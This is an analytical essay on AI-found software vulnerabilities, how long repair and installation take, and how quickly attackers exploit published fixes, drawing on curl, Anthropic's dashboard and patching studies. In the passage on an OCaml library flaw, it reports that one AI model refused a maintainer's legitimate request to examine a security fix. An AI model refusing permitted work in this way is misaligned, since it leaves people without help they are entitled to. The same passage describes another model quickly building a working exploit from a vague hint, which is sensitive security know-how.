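A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has found, before anyone checks it. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and about 28,000 candidates had neither been reviewed nor sent directly to a maintainer. The confirmation rate may be different for these, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious.

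After review, findings can wait again to be reported to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known. Anthropic says many more are real but unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Each project received seven or eight reports on average and produced slightly less than one known fix.

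### What the 12% leaves out

Dividing 629 by 5,087 gives 12%, but this is not the share of flaws that maintainers succeed in fixing. Some of the reports were only two days old. The 3,225 findings that skipped outside review may include false alarms, which need no fix. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic probably misses some of these fixes because it has to find them itself.

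Duplicate reports also distort the count. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the company's reports duplicated others it had made. It stopped counting the duplicates, so the total number of reports was lower in November than in October. Any duplicates it has not noticed still make the patched share look too small.

In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. Over the next 164 days, it reported about 640 more flaws a month and learned of just under 100 more patches a month. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

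The age of the reports can't explain all of this. By November, every report in the May count was more than five months old, well past the customary 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, 61% of them would still have had no known fix. False alarms, duplicates and unannounced fixes must account for some of these, but the published figures don't show how many.

Maintainers also appear to fix serious flaws first. In the May figures, they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%), compared with about 2% of the rest, so the backlog is probably less dangerous than its size implies. Anthropic added that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can only cover flaws that already had a patch. Like the Qualys median for closed cases, it leaves out those still open.

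Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that so few of the flaws had patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic now partly addresses this objection by publishing a hash of each finding in a ledger on the dashboard. The hash is a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered them. Until then, the hash cannot show that the flaw is real, or why its maintainer has not fixed it.

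Maintainers say fixes wait because they have too much to do. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. The request is reasonable because once a maintainer is working at full capacity, further reports only move flaws from Anthropic's queue to the maintainer's, and someone has to read them all to find out which matter most. Maintainers would still fix almost as many flaws if reports came more slowly, as long as the finder sent the worst ones first.

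### A report a day at curl

The maintainers of curl have described this pressure in unusual detail. curl is an open-source tool and library that transfers data over the internet. Its developers estimate that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain about 30 billion copies. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. No company owns curl, but some companies pay for support, which lets a few people work on it full time.

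Stenberg recalls that in 2025 people used AI to send curl reports of flaws that did not exist, often in the hope of a reward, and that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5%. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. From March, it received more reports, and they were much better. By April, about 15% or 16% were real vulnerabilities, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

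Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, wrote that more than one report a day was arriving in late May, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was spending almost all his days on the reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) writes that each report in 2025 occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or between 10 and 84 hours a week at one report a day. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

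Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk in October, Stenberg (2026) says each issue takes hours to days of work, but "the fix itself is usually quick" once the team has confirmed a flaw. Most of the time goes to understanding the report, deciding whether the problem affects security, tracing when the mistake entered the code, and writing the advisory. The slides cite an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them, at half an hour each, cost $128,000.

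A scan of curl shows why maintainers can't easily skip checking reports. The project had joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, and on 5 November an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and the change suggested in the remaining one would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Stenberg gives these figures in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and adds that 11 of the bugs were still waiting for attention when he wrote.

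Of the findings in curl, 91% were real problems, close to the 94% that outside firms confirmed on Anthropic's dashboard, but the maintainers judged only 11% to be vulnerabilities. That 11% is probably lower than it would be for software in general, because other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly and the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, most findings can be real problems without being ones that users need to worry about.

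The curl team has tried several ways to cope, including refusing all vulnerability reports during July except those from customers with support contracts. The maintainers rested and returned to features and improvements that the reports had pushed aside. When the pause ended, Stenberg (2026) knew of no harm from it, though he said it was too early to be sure. No company bought a support contract because of the pause.

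Since 26 October, the curl team has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, and sees no way to avoid it. The team had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but somebody else could then have assigned them CVE numbers. It is becoming stricter about what it counts as a flaw, partly because every curl CVE creates work for security teams around the world.

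One report justified much of this effort. An Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. curl received the report on 15 September, confirmed it within hours, and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. It released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. Most of the 29-day repair lag was spent preparing a careful release, so hiring more people to write patches would not have shortened it much.

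By the time of the November scan, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during the year. Further discovery was still improving the software, but many of the newer findings were so trivial that Stenberg was considering whether to leave the scanning programme. For a team this short of time, another trivial report may not be worth reading. This supports the middle claim, that further discovery gives defenders almost nothing, but here the limit is the maintainers' time rather than the owners'.

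### Fixed in the code but not in the release

A maintainer can also fix a flaw without giving owners anything to install. Developers usually make changes in a project's main branch, the working copy of the code that will become the next version. Most owners run a released version, and many projects support several at once. To protect these owners, the maintainer has to copy the fix into each supported release (backporting) and then publish an update.

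Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched well-known open-source projects for flaws that maintainers had fixed in the main branch but not in the latest release. He called these omissions backport gaps in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, and said his results were "in the thousands".

The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. The note attached to the change often cited a security advisory number, which made the most serious gaps easy to find. Nisimi blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so one of them has to choose where to copy each fix. Some projects have a label meant to start the copying automatically, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. Small teams also tend to spend their time on features instead.

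The interview gives no exact count or breakdown by severity, so "thousands" is only a rough estimate. Some gaps may be short delays before the next planned release. curl's new policy deliberately allows such delays for less severe flaws. The team merges each fix publicly as soon as it works, and the release may follow weeks later.

A backport gap is worse than an ordinary repair delay in one respect. While a flaw is known only from a private report, an attacker has to find it independently. Once the fix is in the main branch, anyone can read it, but owners of the released version have no update to install, and their deployment lag starts only when one is released.

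The dashboard's last row lists 629 patched flaws. On its main page, Anthropic describes these as flaws for which maintainers have "created and released fixes", but its glossary defines the category as flaws for which a patch "has landed". A patch can land in the main branch long before a release includes it. If Anthropic counts by the glossary definition, fewer than 629 of the fixes may have been available to install.

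### Can AI write the fixes?

If AI can find thousands of flaws, it might also repair them, and results have improved quickly. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) notes that an early Google system fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's own test set. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a much more rigorous test of newer tools by a group at Georgia Tech. The group gave ten combinations of AI model and coding tool up to three attempts to fix each of 63 crashes, which were caused by flaws that the organisers of a US government competition had planted in 24 open-source projects.

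The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%. A Claude model from 2025 had correctly fixed 33. The software ran automatic checks on every patch, and the researchers then read all 630 results by hand. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, depending on the combination. Some broke a normal function of the program. Others stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by enlarging a storage area instead of correcting the calculation that overfilled it.

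1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reported far worse results. The company, which makes a password manager, tested how well OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six recent flaws in real software, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. It calls patches that look like fixes but contain defects FLAWED, short for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

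The researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Keith Hoodlet, one of them, told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that the flaws averaged about 9.1 out of 10 in severity and were less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. Each complete fix also required changes in several files, functions or routes through the code.

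Each model tried to fix each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts for each combination of three technical set-ups and nine prompts. Some prompts accurately described the cause and the right fix, and others were misleading. The researchers discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real patch. The breakdown of failures in the last three rows comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

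| Result of the patch | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to attack | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile, meaning they blocked the route the attack had used but left the dangerous code in place, where another attack might reach it.

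Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. An overloaded maintainer who uses a model to repair a flaw may therefore be less likely to get a clean fix if the report gives the wrong cause.

Half of the AI patches failed in this test, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary flaws. The thousands of attempts cover only six flaws, and success varied greatly between them. The average also includes deliberately wrong prompts. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. The 31% for accurate guidance is the fairer figure for hard flaws, and Team Atlanta's 71% may be closer for a broader range. Both tests used models from the first half of 2026, so at the recent rate of improvement the results probably understate what AI can do now.

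Anthropic, however, reports that in May, companies using its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a model older than the one 1Password tested. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without volunteers or coordinated disclosure. But it does not say how many companies took part, how serious or difficult the flaws were, how many attempted fixes the companies rejected, or whether anyone later tested the patches as 1Password did.

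The two results are compatible. An engineer who knows the program can reject three bad patches and keep the fourth, and this would count as one success in Anthropic's total and three failures in 1Password's. An attempt costs an average of $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other. If a quarter of attempts are clean, a clean patch costs about ten dollars to produce, and working out which one is clean costs much more.

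Better checking therefore helps more than making patches easier to produce. Team Atlanta found that having a model choose among patches from several tools usually worked better than relying on the best single tool, and that choosing among three patches provided most of the benefit. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running the software instead of only reading the code, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

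More recent research has run into the same difficulty of closing a flaw without breaking the program. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined failed repairs to applications built around language models. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal behaviour, but not both. In November, *Not Just Any Example* (2026) proposed guiding models with fix patterns, the recurring ways programmers have repaired similar flaws. The approach still falls short on harder repairs.

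At curl, writing the fix was usually the quick part, so a tool that wrote perfect patches would save only some of the work. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the change. A tool that could reliably tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug would probably save Stenberg's team more time than one that wrote perfect patches.

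### Where repair takes longer than installation

Which delay is longer depends mainly on who maintains the software and how updates reach the people who run it.

| Software | Getting a fix released | Getting it installed | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Firefox | engineers working long days | automatic, after a restart | repair |
| A company's own web application | its staff must check and fix each flaw | it controls the servers | usually repair |
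| Open-source projects without enough maintainers | often more than five months | varies | usually repair |
| Cisco and F5 network equipment | paid teams at large vendors | medians of over 230 days for two heavily attacked flaws | deployment |
| wolfSSL or curl inside other products | a day to write wolfSSL's fix; 29 days to release curl's most urgent one | depends on every manufacturer, and may never happen | deployment |

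The judgements about company applications and small projects are the least certain, because no study has followed the same flaws from report to installation of the fix. Large vendors released far more fixes in 2026 without slowing down, so the delay for their products is mostly in installing fixes, except where the products update themselves.

Fixes for the same piece of software can be delayed at both stages. This year, staff at a large American power company found an outdated copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder and asked the curl team to upgrade it. The team could not, Stenberg explains, because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. curl had already released the fixes, but the power company first had to find out whose program was using the old copy.

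A day of repair lag is usually less dangerous than a day of deployment lag, because a privately reported flaw is still secret while its fix is being written. Most of the danger can therefore come during deployment even when repair takes longer.

Slow repair also limits how many updates owners receive. If AI made checking and repair as easy as discovery, developers would soon release updates for the roughly 4,460 reported flaws without a known fix, and updates for many of the 28,000 unchecked candidates could follow. Firefox users would hardly notice, but manufacturers who build open-source libraries into their products would have to adopt far more fixes, and owners who already take months to update their servers would have more to install.

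## How quickly attackers use a flaw once a fix is public

A privately reported flaw stops being secret when its fix comes out, because the fix shows attackers where the mistake was. Time to exploit is the time from the public disclosure of a flaw to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. If an owner removes the flaw R days after disclosure and attacks begin E days after disclosure, the exposure window is

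max(0, R − E)

An owner who takes 43 days to install a fix has no exposure if attacks begin on day 63. The exposure lasts 38 days if attacks begin on day 5, and 50 days if they began a week before disclosure. Even an owner who installs the fix on the day it appears is exposed for that earlier week. The formula gives the period in which a break-in is possible but not how likely one is, because E marks the first known attack on anybody, and attackers may reach a particular owner much later or never.

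### What a fix gives away

An operating system has millions of lines of code, and a flaw may be in just one of them. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so an attacker who compares the old version with the new one can see which part of the program to study, and often what kind of mistake it contains. The attacker still has to work out how to use the mistake but no longer has to search for it. Keeping the source code private doesn't prevent this. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, writes that hundreds of researchers study the patches for closed software from companies such as Apple and Microsoft, with tools that make the job easier every year.

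In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng showed that a computer could do much of this work. Their system compared five Microsoft programs before and after a security update and automatically produced exploits for the old versions. They warned that when a vendor releases an update gradually, those who receive it first can attack the machines still waiting. Any staged rollout carries this risk, including the one the Australian health teams used to catch bad patches on their desktops.

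General-purpose AI models have since made the step easier and opened it to people without specialist tools. Murphy and Stone's 2025 exercise took hours with a model that is now long out of date. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded on 13 when given the public description of each flaw, but on only one without the descriptions. Current models can find many flaws unaided, so a description probably helps them less, but they still don't have to search for the flaw when they have one.

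Madhavapeddy also lists recent attacks that came soon after a flaw was announced. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a demonstration attack. For a flaw in Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, the interval was 20 hours.

The amount of published attack code is a less reliable sign of how quickly attacks begin. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, but much of the growth in that number came from AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or did not work. *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (Help Net Security) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found no consistent link between the release of exploit code and the timing of attacks. Cyentia found that detected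 attacks rose fivefold when code came out. This seems to contradict Mandiant's finding, but code could increase the number of attacks without making the first one happen sooner.

PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, notes that reviewers like small, clean patches because they are easy to check, but such patches also show attackers precisely what the flaw is. PentesterLab suggests that maintainers might make broader changes, though these are harder to test, or do some of the preparatory work in an earlier release.

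### How long a secret lasts in open source

When several vendors have to fix the same flaw, they usually agree to an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret until a set date. Jericho argues that embargoes have always leaked and that a leak becomes more likely with every party added. If each party independently has a 5% chance of leaking, an embargo holds 90% of the time with two parties and 36% of the time with twenty. In 2023 a company published its own advisory on a set of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days before the agreed date.

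Open-source projects have a particular difficulty because they normally write their fixes in public. The Linux kernel team has often relied on fixing flaws openly without saying that the changes matter for security. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by jefftk, contrasts this practice with coordinated disclosure. The practice failed in May 2026 for Dirty Frag, a serious kernel flaw that Hyunwoo Kim had reported privately. A security researcher who watches kernel changes posted a link to the fix without comment. Another, who had no inside knowledge, worked out what it repaired and published an attack on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Kim then released the full details.

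Jericho does not attribute that leak to AI, and people have been spotting quiet security fixes in this way for years. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks AI has made the problem much worse. In August a trading firm reported a flaw in an OCaml web server library. The flaw could let a visitor read files outside the folder the server was meant to share. Before studying the proposed repair, Madhavapeddy told an AI agent only roughly where to look. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and the agent built a working attack in under a minute.

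Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly so that other developers could review it. About ten minutes later, requests matching the flaw began reaching Madhavapeddy's website. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the flaw was reported on 11 August and the fix became public on 14 August. Owners could install the fix only about a week later, when the new version came out.

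Madhavapeddy concludes that keeping a flaw's details secret no longer protects users. An unusual code change or a question on a mailing list may be enough for an agent to work out the flaw, and maintainers who keep quiet also lose the help of outside reviewers.

The agent's success from a vague hint is better evidence for this account's conclusion than the ten-minute probe. The probe followed a public fix, which no embargo covered, and its timing on one website could be partly coincidence, because automated scanners try this general kind of request on public web servers all the time. The agent's success shows that an embargo can fail without anybody leaking the details, but the agent knew which library to search and what sort of mistake to look for. When nothing leaks, outsiders know neither, and their chance of finding the flaw depends on whether they were going to search that code anyway.

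Giving up embargoes would also let attackers learn of flaws before fixes exist. The security company Wiz found October's serious PHP flaws on 19 August and reported them five days later, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. PHP's team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released the fix on 21 October. Publishing the flaws when Wiz reported them would have left a large part of the web without a fix for 58 days. But the embargo gave owners no extra time to install the fix, because demonstration attacks were spreading on the day the fix was released.

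Some maintainers want less secrecy for a more practical reason. Stanley, who handles reports for several large projects with a 90-day limit, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" and that handling every report in private was adding to the strain. curl decided to take its less serious reports in public for a similar reason.

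Anthropic and Mozilla withhold the details of a flaw for a while after a fix. This protects owners who are slow to install the fix only while the flaw is hard to work out from the fix itself. AI probably weakens this protection more than it weakens embargoes, because an attacker who can have a model read the fix does not need the report.

### Why the average can fall below zero

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). It fell from 32 days to five in 2023 (Breaker Rolfe, 2024, *Google Mandiant*), then to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 (Help Net Security, 2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

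A negative mean doesn't by itself show that attackers usually use flaws before a fix is public. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after the fix, and a tenth 115 days before its fix. The mean is −7 days, although owners had five days to patch in nine of the ten cases. Zero-days pull the mean down in this way, and a few that attackers used for months before the fix lower it more than many they used for a day.

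Of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 in Mandiant's data, attackers used 97 as zero-days, before a patch existed. They were most likely to start exploiting the other 41 within a month of the patch, and had started exploiting nearly all of them within six months. For an owner deciding how fast to install fixes, the timing of those 41 is more useful than the overall mean, which includes attacks that began before there was a fix to install.

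The fall below zero doesn't show the effect of AI either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), also at Google, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a surge in zero-days is unlikely to explain the fall. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and all the data predate Mythos Preview. The −7 days figure mostly reflects flaws that attackers found for themselves, although Madhavapeddy cites it in support of the argument about rumours.

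Patching still matters after a zero-day attack. In 2025, at least two groups broke into Microsoft SharePoint servers through a flaw that had no patch, and at least three more used it after Microsoft released patches in late July. That flaw's time to exploit is negative, but an owner who installed the patch immediately would have kept out the later groups, unless someone had already broken in.

### Three days or eighty

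VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, which is longer than CISA's, and measures from the day a flaw's CVE entry appears. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, found that 28.96% of the 884 flaws added in 2025 were attacked on or before that day, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.43% of 495 flaws, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The median time from CVE publication to evidence of an attack also fell, from 120 days to 80.

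The times varied widely around that median. For 39% of the 495 flaws, the first evidence of an attack dated from before publication or within 31 days after it. For 30%, it came more than a year after publication, including 55 flaws for which it came more than four years after. An owner who has left an old flaw unpatched because nobody has attacked it can still be attacked through it later.

The publication date of a CVE entry also doesn't always show when a flaw became public. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws had been disclosed elsewhere (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). In August, the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE number instead of two or three days (Willison, 2026). If an entry appears three weeks after the fix, an attack 10 days after the fix counts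 as happening before publication. Longer delays would therefore make attackers look faster, which could explain part of the drop in the median. They could not explain the fall in the share of flaws attacked by publication day, because they would have raised that share.

The security company Rapid7 reports much shorter times (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the third quarter of 2026, attacks on high- and critical-severity flaws began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked began within a week. Of the 43 newly exploited flaws it tracked, 34 required no login and no user action. Only 8% of the threat reports it followed described AI as a working part of an attack, so attackers either achieved much of this speed without AI or used AI without anyone noticing.

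| Measurement | Clock starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | release of the patch | mean −7 days |
| Flashpoint, 2025, as quoted by Moody's | disclosure | mean 44 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | publication of the CVE entry | median 80 days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | disclosure | mean 3 days |

The differences probably come more from which flaws each source counts than from how it measures time. VulnCheck includes flaws of any age for which it has newly found evidence of attacks, many of them in website add-ons. A sample of serious, recent flaws leaves out most of those that attackers are slow to use, because nobody yet knows which of this year's flaws they will first use in 2028. This can also make attackers seem faster in recent years than in earlier ones. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue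 fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, but that time partly depends on how quickly CISA acts.

All of these figures, including Flashpoint's average, cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so they do not mean that attackers will use a typical new flaw within three days, or within 80.

### Attacks on day 63, day 5 and day 0

The number of systems still unfixed when an exploit arrives depends on how quickly attackers exploit the flaw and how quickly owners apply the fix. Suppose that after a fix is released, owners apply it to half of the remaining unfixed systems every 43 days. (That figure is Verizon's median, which measures something narrower.) The share still unfixed on day t is then 2^(−t/43). This share is 36% if an exploit arrives on day 63, Mandiant's average for 2018, and 92% if it arrives on day 5, the average for 2023.

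The table adds a faster group of owners, with a half-life of 10 days. "Days exposed" is the average number of days per system from when the exploit arrives to when the owner installs the fix. Systems fixed before the exploit arrives count as zero.

| Exploit arrives on | Unfixed, 43-day half-life | Days exposed | Unfixed, 10-day half-life | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 36% | 22 | 1% | 0.2 |
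| Day 30 | 62% | 38 | 13% | 2 |
| Day 5 | 92% | 57 | 71% | 10 |
| Day 0 | 100% | 62 | 100% | 14 |

For the slow group, most of the added exposure came when attackers went from starting on day 63 to starting on day 5. If they start within ten minutes instead of five days, that adds less than five days to the existing 57 days of exposure, and they can gain almost nothing more by getting faster. Cutting the half-life from 43 days to 10 would remove more than 40 days of exposure, whether attackers take five days or ten minutes.

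Owners who patch quickly are affected proportionally more when an exploit arrives on day 0 instead of day 5. With a patching half-life of two days, which a program that updates itself might achieve, only 18% of systems are still unpatched on day 5, compared with all of them on day 0. The earlier exploit raises average exposure from half a day to nearly three days. That is still far below the slow group's average, but it removes most of the advantage these owners had.

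If attacks begin a week before the fix is public, every system is exposed for seven more days. For owners with the two-day half-life, those seven days are most of their total exposure, and installing the fix faster can't reduce them.

### Lohn and Jackson's model of the race

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines whether automation would matter most in writing exploits, writing patches or installing patches. Its model combines a curve for each of these three activities.

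For installation they used a simple exponential with β = 1/144 a day, which gives a half-life of about 100 days. For attackers, they took the share of flaws that have an exploit t days after disclosure to be

0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079t)

This comes to 24% on day 5 and 52% on day 55. For patch writing, they noted that 78% of fixes are ready by the time a flaw becomes public, and fitted a curve of delays for the other 22%. They assumed that the three stages are independent.

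The share of systems that attackers can exploit is the share still unpatched multiplied by the share of flaws with an exploit. It peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year.

Removing the patch-writing delay completely makes little difference. Using the published curves, the peak would fall only from 41% to 36%. The other two kinds of automation matter much more, as the same curves show for flaws whose fix is ready on the day of disclosure:

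| Change | Highest share exploitable | Average days exploitable per system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, on day 45 | 85 |
| Every flaw has an exploit at once | 100%, on day 0 | 144 |
| Installation five times as fast | 21%, on day 10 | 11 |
| Both | 100%, on day 0 | 29 |

When installation becomes five times as fast, exposure falls to about an eighth, because many systems now get the fix before an exploit exists. If exploits are instant, no system can get the fix first, and exposure falls only to a fifth of what it would be at the old installation speed. Even so, owners are exposed for 29 days instead of the original 85. Lohn and Jackson also concluded that partial progress on installation could outweigh even instant exploits, but they warned that it would be hard to achieve, for much the same reasons that owners delay now.

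The model's inputs come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, and the exploit curve is the most outdated. It describes people writing exploits over weeks and months, so for flaws that AI can handle, the "instant" case projected in 2022 is now closer to the truth. That case is still an upper limit on danger, because attackers may not use every exploit they have.

The installation curve is too slow for many systems and oversimplifies patching on all of them. Its 100-day half-life comes from Nappa and colleagues' data on desktop programs, many of which did not yet update themselves. The curve leaves 82% of systems unfixed on day 28 and 53% on day 91, while the latest Qualys figures, counted from the day CISA lists a flaw, are 35% and 21%. After a year the two nearly agree, at 8% and 9%, because real patching starts faster and then slows down. The stages are also not independent, since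 the administrators who patched OpenSSL only after a worm appeared were reacting to attackers.

These two corrections have opposite effects on average exposure. With a 43-day half-life and instant exploits, the average is 62 days, compared with 85 days in the original model. With a 232-day median, like the one Qualys found for Cisco equipment, it would be about 335 days if the fixes followed the same kind of curve.

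Lohn and Jackson's finding that patch writing plays a small role is also now open to doubt. Their model measures time from disclosure, so it omits the thousands of flaws waiting in maintainers' private queues. That was reasonable while private reports stayed private. If embargoes fail more often, or projects start publishing reports before they have a fix, more flaws will join the 22% whose patches came late, and delays in writing patches will matter more than the model found.

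## Whether attackers would have found the same flaws anyway

The strong claim, that further discovery leaves defenders worse off, depends on how often attackers would find the same flaws on their own. When attackers learn of a flaw only because defenders published a fix, the discovery endangers owners who are slow to install it. But if attackers would have found the flaw anyway, the fix gives owners protection they would otherwise have lacked.

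### Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) makes the best-known argument for something like the strong claim. It compares two ways a flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw and the vendor publishes a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw at the same time and break into machines whose owners have not updated. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it secretly until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a fix, and the same public attacks follow.

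An attacker's discovery is worse, because the secret attacks come on top of the public ones. But a researcher who has just found a flaw can also keep quiet, and if nobody else ever finds it, it does no harm at all. If r is the chance that an attacker finds it later, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

r × (harm from secret attacks + harm after publication) > harm after publication

If secret attacks would do 60 units of harm and public ones 40, r has to be above 40%.

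Rescorla thought publishing usually fails this test, for three reasons. First, owners install fixes slowly, so the harm after publication is large. Second, secret attacks do limited harm, because few attackers know about the flaw and a victim eventually notices. By one estimate at the time, the average time from discovery to leak was about a month. Third, r is small, because programs contain many flaws and people find them in roughly random order.

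Rescorla looked for evidence on the third reason in a US government database, using 1,391 flaws whose age could be estimated. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer as a program ages. The discovery rate showed no clear downward trend in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Even the reading of the data most favourable to a decline gave undiscovered flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

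Rescorla also considered the case where attackers eventually find every flaw. Publishing a flaw would then only bring the harm forward, and people generally prefer a later loss to the same loss now. With an average wait of about four years and a discount rate of 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery does at least 12% more harm than a researcher's. At a discount rate of 12%, the attacker's discovery would have to do at least 52% more harm.

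This part of the argument depends heavily on how long attackers would take to find the flaw. If they would take three months on average, the two thresholds fall to about 1% and 3% under the same formula, and almost any period of secret attacks would justify publishing.

The paper's conclusion applies only to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. Rescorla thought that research into finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile, and allowed that the calculation could change if a vendor fixed a flaw without revealing it, such as in a regular update to closed-source software. AI models that can work out from a patch what it repaired make it harder to hide a flaw this way.

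### Does searching use up the flaws?

The paper drew immediate objections. In a mailing-list discussion that June, Simon (2004) wrote that experience pointed to a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and those others are likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, criticised the data. People who report a flaw often test only recent versions of a program, so the database could make old flaws look new. Its publication dates could be wrong by months, and it omitted many flaws found before the CVE system began in 1999. Some of these errors favour Rescorla's opponents, as Rescorla had pointed out, but they make any trend hard to measure.

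Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, went through the code of OpenBSD by hand to work out when each of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 had entered it. Of these, 87 were in the code from the start of the period. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. The best-fitting statistical model gave an expected rate of one report every 20 days at the beginning and one every 42 days at the end. It estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws.

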